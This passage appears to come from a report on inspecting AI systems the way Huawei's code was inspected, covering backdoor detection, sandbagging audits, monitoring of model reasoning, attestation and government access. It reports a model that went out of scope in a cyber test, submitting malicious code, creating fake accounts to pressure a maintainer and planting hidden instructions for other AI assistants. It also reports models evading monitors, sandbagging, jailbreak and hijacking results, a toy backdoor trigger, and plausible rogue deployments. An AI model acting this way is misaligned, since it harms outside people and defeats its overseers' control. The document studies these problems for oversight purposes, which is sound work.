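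Poor reports make the backlog worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, judged six to be minor, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Of the Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

A government centre would have some advantages over Glasswing. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who never asked for thousands of reports, while a company under inspection has paid engineers and risks losing a market. Microsoft's figures suggest that such a company can repair thousands of flaws a year when it wants to. But its customers then have to test and install the updates, which is already straining their security teams. Phone companies would have to do the same for every batch of repairs to their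 equipment.

Fixing accidental flaws also makes sabotage easier to detect. If a company fixes 990 of its 999 accidental flaws, the untidy product in the earlier table becomes the tidy one, and a planted flaw looks more suspicious. Finding the flaws without fixing them does not have this effect.

### Tests on planted backdoors

Most of this evidence concerns accidental flaws, which nobody has tried to hide. Grabowski and his colleagues, working with the software company Quesma, tested models on deliberate backdoors. They added malicious code to several open-source programs, including a web server and a program that assigns network addresses, and compiled them into binaries. They gave each model a binary without its source code, along with standard analysis tools. To pass most of the tasks, the model had to identify the function that contained the backdoor.

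In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server in five minutes. The backdoor ran any command hidden in a web request. The model listed the outside functions that the server's components used, identified one that runs commands, and traced where the commands came from.

In one of the failures, Grabowski and colleagues had added seven lines to the network-address program so that it would run any command a stranger sent in a certain type of message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the function and the instruction that ran the command, but it didn't check where the command came from and concluded that this was probably a normal feature. The researchers had not tried to disguise the backdoor, but it resembled something the program legitimately did, and a real saboteur would aim for the same resemblance.

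Across the models, 28% of the tests on clean binaries also produced false alarms, reporting a backdoor or another problem that was not there. At that rate, a centre that checked 1,000 clean programs and one sabotaged one would get about 280 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of detecting the sabotaged program. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that found 46% of the backdoors without any false alarms. However, the benchmark has only 33 tasks, far too few to show that a model meets the researchers' target of fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 clean files.

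These scores are almost certainly out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since February. A government centre would also give its models the source code, which is easier to analyse than a binary. But the researchers said a skilled person could spot their backdoors fairly easily. A state could run the latest public models on its own backdoor and keep rewriting it until none of them detected it. Inspectors would then need methods that the saboteur could not try out beforehand, such as private models or secret tests.

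AI reviewers therefore make sabotage much easier to find, especially when the saboteur relies on nobody having time to read the code. They are less helpful for telling whether a flaw was deliberate. In Quesma's test, the researchers knew which code was malicious because they had written it. A model that finds a missing length check in a real product will struggle as much as a human inspector to tell why it is missing, unless it can also examine the code's history and the engineers' messages.

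### What inspection can do without proof

Inspection can make sabotage slower and riskier, even without proof of intent and even if each inspection is fairly weak. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of spotting a backdoor in any one release, and the saboteur needs it to survive ten releases. If the chances are independent, the backdoor has only an 11% chance of lasting that long. They aren't independent if inspectors run the same tools over the same code each time, so inspectors need to vary their methods. The contributor who planted the XZ backdoor spent about two years on the effort, and the backdoor was discovered about a month after its first release.

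Inspection also helps phone companies see where their networks need protection, as it did with Huawei's broadband flaws in 2019. The companies can block outsiders from reaching the faulty code, watch for unusual traffic and demand a fix. These measures work whether a flaw was planted or accidental. They may also protect against flaws the inspectors missed, because a backdoor is of little use to an attacker who can't send it a message.

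The government can also set conditions that apply whatever the supplier's motive. It can require a supplier to keep an accurate record of every change, explain every file in a release, produce repeatable builds and repair serious flaws by a deadline. These practices help honest suppliers too, and they make sabotage harder to hide. If a supplier repeatedly fails to meet the conditions, the government can refuse its products because nobody can inspect them properly, without having to prove that anyone meant harm.

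## Can a frontier model be inspected the way source code was?

An AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way the inspectors in Banbury read Huawei's code. Inspectors would therefore know little about how a model behaves even if the company recorded every change to its software and explained every file in it.

Imagine a very small model that has to refuse dangerous requests, and whose program comes down to one line:

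`if (a * danger + b * phrase > 0.5) refuse();`

The value of `danger` is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one. The value of `phrase` is 1 if the request contains the words "purple harbour lantern" and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are `a` and `b`, and this is what the model does with two different sets of them:

| Request | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers | Answers |
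| Harmless, with the phrase | Answers | Answers |
| Dangerous | Refuses | Refuses |
| Dangerous, with the phrase | Refuses | Answers |

The second set of weights contains a backdoor. It works like the secret code 40417 in the electronic lock, but the program is identical for both sets of weights, so an inspector who read only the program would find nothing. With only two weights, the inspector could look at them and ask why one is −1. A real model has billions of weights, none of them labelled "phrase", and a single behaviour usually depends on many of them.

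TikTok's recommendation system already had part of this problem, because inspectors could have read its formula without learning which videos people would see. But that system only chose among existing videos, while a frontier model can write text and software and often operates other programs, so inspectors would have far more behaviour to check.

Reading the code is still worthwhile because the program that loads the weights, passes on users' messages and connects the model to other computers is ordinary software, which can contain flaws and backdoors. What the Huawei centre learned about inspecting code applies to that program, but inspectors need other methods for the model itself.

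### Testing how the model behaves

The most obvious method is to give the model a large number of tasks and look at the results. Inspectors can do this through the same connection customers use, without seeing the weights.

If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, inspectors can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. The estimate doesn't cover other kinds of request. Ordinary requests don't contain "purple harbour lantern", so no number of them would reveal the backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a tester trying 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all.

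Testers can narrow the search by trying phrases that a saboteur would plausibly choose, or by starting from a known incident. But they can't rule out a phrase they haven't tried, just as a customer who tests a lock from outside can't rule out that another key opens it.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model conceals what it can do. This is a serious problem for governments and companies that use tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber attacks, to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways it could come about. A developer could deliberately train a model to fail the tests, or cause it to fail them by accident, for instance by hiding a dangerous ability while trying to remove it. A future model might also sandbag in pursuit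 of a goal of its own.

### Can auditors find what somebody has hidden?

Researchers can test how good auditors are by hiding something in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a blind game like this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). It inspired a game by Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They made theirs harder by including decoy models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so that auditors might wrongly flag them.

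One team prepared five models based on a single open model from Meta. Two were made to sandbag, meaning they performed badly on certain tests unless the request contained a password, and the other three were decoys. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

In the first phase the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, varying the instructions and examining internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still got three of the five wrong, the same score they would have had by accusing every model without examining any.

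In the same game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was an unreliable way to identify the ones that were. But an inspector who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to identify them, and can train every model a little before testing it.

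To use further training, inspectors need the weights, or a service that lets them adjust the model, and at least one good answer for the task they are worried about. Training on a different task didn't work in the game, so the method does little to reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Models that hide their abilities behind a password may also be easier to unlock than models that came to hide them in some other way.

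Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from an easier practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. The game was also deliberately unfair to the auditors, but it is the right test for a government that distrusts a developer, because the auditors' opponents could train the models specifically to fool them.

### Reading the model's internal activity

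Each time a model processes a request, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations. Inspectors with access to the weights can record the activations and look for patterns in them.

A linear probe is one of the simplest tools for this. Researchers collect activations from honest and deceptive answers, then find a weighted sum of them that tends to be high for the deceptive ones. They can calculate the same sum while the model does something new. In the auditing game, such a probe correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, and did better than reading the answers. But the decoys' double negatives also triggered it, and the auditors had trouble deciding how far to trust it. Because a probe learns from examples, it may miss a kind of deception they didn't include.

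Other tools are designed to translate activations into words. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations by measuring how small changes in the activations would affect what the model writes, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that very noisy measurements at some positions corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations together and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. It was better at picking up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Even so, an inspector gets a list of words that probably relate to what the model is doing, which is much less precise than a line of code that specifies exactly what a program will do.

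For years, some researchers hoped to close that gap by working out a model's whole mechanism piece by piece, which might have let inspectors read a model almost as they read a program. Two of the leading teams have since turned to more immediate work. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it in some of its monitoring. Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

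### When the written reasoning runs out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which has made them much easier to inspect. If a model writes that it is about to deceive its user, inspectors can see this without interpreting its activations. Monitoring programs, often AI models themselves, read this reasoning together with a record of the model's actions.

This evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

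According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could manage only problems that would take the student six minutes. A model that can do this much silently could also plan something harmful without leaving a written trace.

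AISI also asked models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result is evidence of what they can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. In a separate test in a simulated computer system, recent models were better at getting past a monitor that had access only to their actions.

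Lindsey gives the same trend as a reason to work on reading activations, which don't depend on what a model writes. But these methods are still immature, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't understand well. A centre that relied on written reasoning today might have to replace its main method within a few years.

### Training data and records

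Inspectors can also examine a model's training data, which is the closest thing it has to source code because it largely determines the weights. If somebody planted the "purple harbour lantern" backdoor by training the model on examples of it, those examples should be in the data.

Planted documents would be hard to find by reading the training data. Suppose the data contains ten trillion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words, so reading everything once would take over 300,000 person-years. Random sampling doesn't help much. If 500 of ten billion documents are planted, inspectors who read a random million have about a 5% chance of seeing even one.

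Software can scan all the data, and AI models can flag passages that look strange. This works best when inspectors already suspect something. If a model has behaved badly in a particular way, they can search for documents that might have taught it to. It works less well against examples that look innocent individually. The XZ Utils backdoor was similarly disguised as damaged test files.

Training records can be as useful as the training data. Inspectors can use them to find out who added a batch of documents, which version of the model first changed its behaviour, and what reason the engineers gave at the time. This can help to distinguish sabotage from a mistake, as it did with XZ Utils. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, counts investigating incidents as part of oversight, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring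 them in use.

The weakness is that an AI company chooses what to hand over and could leave out a batch of training data, as Huawei's headquarters left out source code for years. To check, inspectors would have to repeat the training and see whether they got the same weights. That would be enormously expensive for a frontier model, and even with the same data, small differences in how the chips carry out and combine calculations can produce slightly different weights.

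### Is the tested model the one in use?

The Huawei centre spent years trying to establish binary equivalence. The problem at first seems much easier with a model, because nobody has to rebuild anything. Inspectors calculate the hash of the weights file they test, and if the file on the company's servers has the same hash, the two sets of weights are identical.

But companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits before serving it, to save memory and money. This changes the hash even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined a model from the Chinese company Z.ai this summer, it chose the rounded version because that seemed to be what Z.ai gave its own users. CAISI also reproduced some of the company's published test results, partly to make sure that the rounding had not significantly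 damaged the model (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

The weights are also only one part of what a customer uses. A company adds standing instructions that the model receives with every request, filters that block certain questions or answers, and tools such as a web browser. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on maths tests without Z.ai's recommended instructions, which only told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI also tested some American models with the companies' outer safeguards off, to measure the models' full abilities, and on, to see what the public could get them to do. Inspectors who found a model safe with its filters on would know little about the same weights without them.

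An inspector therefore needs a hash of everything that affects the model's behaviour, including the instructions, the filters and the list of tools. Updating any of these produces a new system, and somebody has to decide whether it needs another full examination or only a quick check, much as the Huawei centre had to decide for each new version of a base station.

All of this assumes that inspectors can get access to the company's servers. Without that access, they can still compare the service with a copy of the model they have already examined. Suppose they put the same yes-or-no question to both many times, and get yes 70% of the time from their copy and 60% from the service. With 100 answers from each, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eight, even if the models were identical. With 1,000 answers from each, the chance falls to roughly one in a million. Inspectors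 would normally use many different questions, to have more chances of detecting a substitute model.

A test like this costs little to run and doesn't need the company's help once the inspectors have a copy of the model. It can detect that a company has quietly replaced an expensive model with a cheaper one, but it would miss a model that differs from the inspected copy only when someone types a particular phrase, such as "purple harbour lantern". A company that recognised the inspectors' questions could also use the approved model to answer them and a different model for everyone else.

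Hardware attestation deals with this by moving the check into the chip. The processor contains a secret key that its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads, signs the hash with the key, and sends it to the inspector. The inspector verifies the signature with the chip-maker's public key and compares the hash with the approved one. If the software is set up to include the weights, instructions and filters in the hash, the inspector can check them without seeing them.

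Inspectors then have to trust the chip-maker. The company is also a risk because it owns the machine and could try to extract the key, or exploit a flaw in the approved software after the processor has measured it. A government that distrusted the company's home state would probably not accept attestation from chips made there.

In a newer, mathematical approach, a company publishes a "commitment", which fixes its model's weights without revealing them, and later supplies a proof that those weights produced a particular reply. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) presents FlashProve, a system that can do this. Anthropic argues that a model cannot be reliably identified from its output alone, even when the replies are good, and suggests that such proofs could help check whether companies are obeying limits on AI development.

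FlashProve produced proofs for a large model, with 400 billion weights, at 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on one specialised chip, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is far too high to prove every reply.

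Inspectors might not need a proof for every reply. If a proof costs 80 times as much as the reply itself, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 8% to the company's cost of producing replies. If the company used the wrong model for 5% of its replies and inspectors demanded proofs for 100 chosen at random, they would have about a 0.6% chance of missing the deception. The company must not know in advance which replies inspectors will choose, or it could use the right model for those.

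A valid proof also shows only which weights produced a reply. To connect it to their own tests, inspectors must confirm that the company committed to the weights they examined, and they need a separate check on any filter or tool outside the model. A model with a backdoor can still produce a valid proof, just as source code with a backdoor can produce a matching binary.

### DeepSeek: inspection without the company's help

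DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, publishes the weights of its main models for anyone to download. Huawei and TikTok never published their source code this way. A government that distrusts DeepSeek can therefore examine its models without negotiating for access, and the United States has done so more than once.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, using 19 sets of tests. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other government agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

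| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Resisting "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, the American models with 8% |
| Resisting hijacking, in which hidden instructions divert a model from its task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to obey than the leading American models |
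| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models did so four times as often |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best |

The hijacking tests took place in a simulated office, where hijacked models sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. The cheaper American model was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

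CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so no filter on the company's servers could have changed the answers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that the censorship therefore appeared to be built into the models. This finding is more specific than any about TikTok, where outsiders counted hashtags and argued about the reasons for the differences. It still doesn't establish whether DeepSeek trained its models to repeat these narratives or whether they absorbed them from Chinese text. The cause of the models' poor resistance to hijacking is also unclear, and could be ordinary weak engineering, as the NCSC concluded about Huawei's flaws.

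The American government was not a neutral judge. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". But because the weights are public, a sceptical researcher in any country can repeat at least the public tests, which was never possible with the Huawei centre's findings. CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. When it tested the company's V4 Pro model in April 2026, it found the model cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven sets of tests.

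The 2026 evaluation also shows why a government might want tests that the company has never seen. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The scores on four of its nine sets of tests suggest where the disagreement came from:

| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
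|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek was up to seven points behind on these public tests and between 16 and 34 points behind on the private ones. The difference may arise because questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, or because a company can concentrate on the skills the test measures. The private tests may also have been harder in ways that suited the American models. CAISI reduced one source of bias by committing to its full set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

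CAISI combined all the scores using a method from school exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). The abilities are then converted to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Because the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, it could hide the fact that a generally mediocre model is unusually good at something dangerous.

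Public weights also make inspection quick. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July. The Huawei centre waited more than a year for the first platform code it needed.

Public weights leave much about a model hidden. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that developers seldom release the training data and training code with them, so a government usually cannot investigate how a model came to behave as it does. A model could also do well on every CAISI test and still contain a secret trigger. CAISI warns that the developers' own online services may give different results from the weights it downloaded, especially on security.

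That last warning matters to anyone who relies on these evaluations. A business that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers can compare hashes to confirm that it has the same files that an inspector examined, but someone who uses DeepSeek's own app cannot, because the model runs on the company's servers.

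## Would a similar centre work for frontier AI developers?

Most leading American developers keep their weights secret, so a government that wants to examine one of their models before release needs either the company's cooperation or a law requiring access. Britain and the United States rely on cooperation, while the European Union has a law.

### Who can examine a frontier model

Britain's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers give it access voluntarily, and can be generous. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* used an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. AISI's researchers have also read models' complete written reasoning and run models without the filters that normally block help with cyber attacks, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

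The American testing centre depends on agreements too. In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let the centre test their major new models before and after release. It was called CAISI when it examined DeepSeek's models, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

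In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what the framework required.

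On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

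Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a developer cannot lawfully refuse an inspection. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, if the company's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through the API that customers use or by other technical means, "including source code". The article does not mention weights, so the Commission would have to rely on the general wording about technical means to demand them.

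Under Article 93 the Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not set up a standing centre. The Commission needs a reason to open an evaluation, whereas the inspectors in Banbury examined Huawei's products every year whether or not anyone suspected a fault.

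| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer refuse access? | Yes | Yes | Not for a model on the EU market |
| Who employs the examiners? | The government | The government | The Commission, which can add outside experts |
| Can it order a repair or withdrawal? | No | No | Yes |

### What the inspectors get to see

Huawei's headquarters sent Banbury incomplete source code for years. TikTok's draft agreement would have given Oracle access to all of the company's code, though reviewing it might have taken years. AISI sees a good deal of what a model does but less of how the company made it. Järviniemi and his colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often took actions that it described as harmful when asked about them separately. They thought the model's safety training might work less well on long tasks than on direct questions.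 They did not test this explanation, which was outside the scope of their investigation and would have required detailed information about the training.

A centre for AI would also have to examine unreleased models, because AI companies use their newest models internally before customers get them. An unreleased Huawei base station, by contrast, could not harm a British phone network. METR, an American research group that assesses dangers from advanced AI, has examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively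 looking for it. The EU's rules fit this danger less well, since they mainly concern models that a company puts on the market.

In Britain the NCSC chose which Huawei products the centre examined, at least until a contract limited this choice in 2020. AISI can design its own tests, but the developer decides which unreleased models to hand over and when. CAISI avoids this problem with Chinese models whose weights are public, so it needs less cooperation from DeepSeek, which the American government distrusts, than from OpenAI.

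### Who employs the inspectors, and who pays

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei's own employees were inspecting Huawei. AISI's researchers work for the government, so that objection does not apply to them. Huawei also had to agree to the centre's budget, whereas developers do not have to agree to AISI's.

Employing evaluators in government has its own difficulties. CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News reported that its staff, who work in an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If the President's advisers want an American company to win a race with China, or are angry with it over something else, the staff may find it hard to publish an unwelcome result.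 The Huawei centre's audits checked for pressure from Huawei, but nobody commissioned a similar audit of pressure from ministers.

Private inspectors have different weaknesses. METR relies on donors, while the auditors that companies are hiring under the Accord will presumably depend on those companies for their fees, much as Oracle would have depended on TikTok. The specialists also know one another. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. In Gyges's view, many of these people could not legally audit Anthropic's accounts. This does not show that METR's conclusions are wrong, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might also make a centre hard to staff,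 as the Huawei centre had trouble hiring 40 people who could pass government vetting.

### Four days with GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI's tests of OpenAI's newest models show how useful voluntary access can be. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, together with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks contained a weak point for the model to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. From 10 to 13 November 2026 AISI set a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra to work on it, with its cyber safeguards off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

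| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be under 5%. The result is therefore solid evidence about this network, although no human defenders were trying to stop the attack and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. It does not measure what the public can do with the model, because OpenAI's safeguards block many such requests.

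AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April the best model could beat only a small, weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the new network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

The episode also shows the limits of AISI's power. OpenAI released the model about a week after the tests ended, and AISI published its findings about two weeks after that. OpenAI had already publicly rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, and AISI independently confirmed that rating. If AISI had disagreed, it could not have made OpenAI wait. The Huawei centre had no such power either, though Oracle would have had it over TikTok's app. Among the public bodies compared above, only the European Commission has anything similar for AI.

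### When the inspection caused the incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests reached people outside it. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had connected the test to the real internet, as it normally did at the time, and the model's cyber safeguards were off.

Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed, but called the incident serious.

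AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, according to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five.

Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident without internet access, with another program imitating replies from the outside world. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers added facts to it suggesting that the maintainer and the internet were real.

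After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 edits. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm.

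A centre for AI has to protect the public from the models it tests, because a model could act outside the laboratory during testing, for example by opening accounts on the internet. The centre cannot assume that a model will stay within a boundary just because it can describe that boundary correctly. The inspectors in Banbury never faced this danger when testing Huawei base stations, which they could attack in a sealed laboratory.

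AISI no longer gives models internet access by default, which is an obvious precaution. But a test without internet access may be less informative if the model behaves differently in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic, which should help, but only until models get better at recognising them.

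Anthropic's reaction showed that it controlled outside testers' access to its models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had paused all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It had found three more incidents in another tester's systems, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. Before resuming, it asked every organisation that tested such models with reduced safeguards to block the internet by default, have the model try to escape from the test system under close supervision before the real test, state which targets are off limits, and monitor every run as it happens.

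These rules are sensible, and Anthropic applies them to its own staff. But the inspected company stopped the inspections and then set the terms for restarting them. A company with something to hide could do the same and give safety as the reason. A government centre with legal powers would need its own safety rules, and an outside body to enforce them, so that a company could demand a safe test but could not cancel it.

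The investigation that followed went better. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. They published separate analyses on the same day, and AISI is giving METR access for a third analysis.

### A verdict based on secret evidence

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's reviewers had access to a fuller internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

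They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and only someone with inside access could have pointed this out. That is the main argument for letting outsiders see secret material. But readers have to take METR's word for it, because they cannot examine the examples. The public also had to trust the Oversight Board's reports on Huawei, though the Board often gave details that a sceptical engineer could at least assess.

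Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or black out any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments. The publication of such a critical review is good evidence that the company did not use its veto to protect itself in this case, but we cannot infer from it what would happen to a review that found the risk unacceptable.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any conclusion depended significantly on the missing material. METR also had much more of Anthropic's internal data this time, whereas the October reviewers had worked only from the risk report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had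 plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outsiders to have this kind of access all the time. In September he committed the company to accepting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

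In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that Congress pass a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at all the leading developers. The law would also let the government block dangerous training and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

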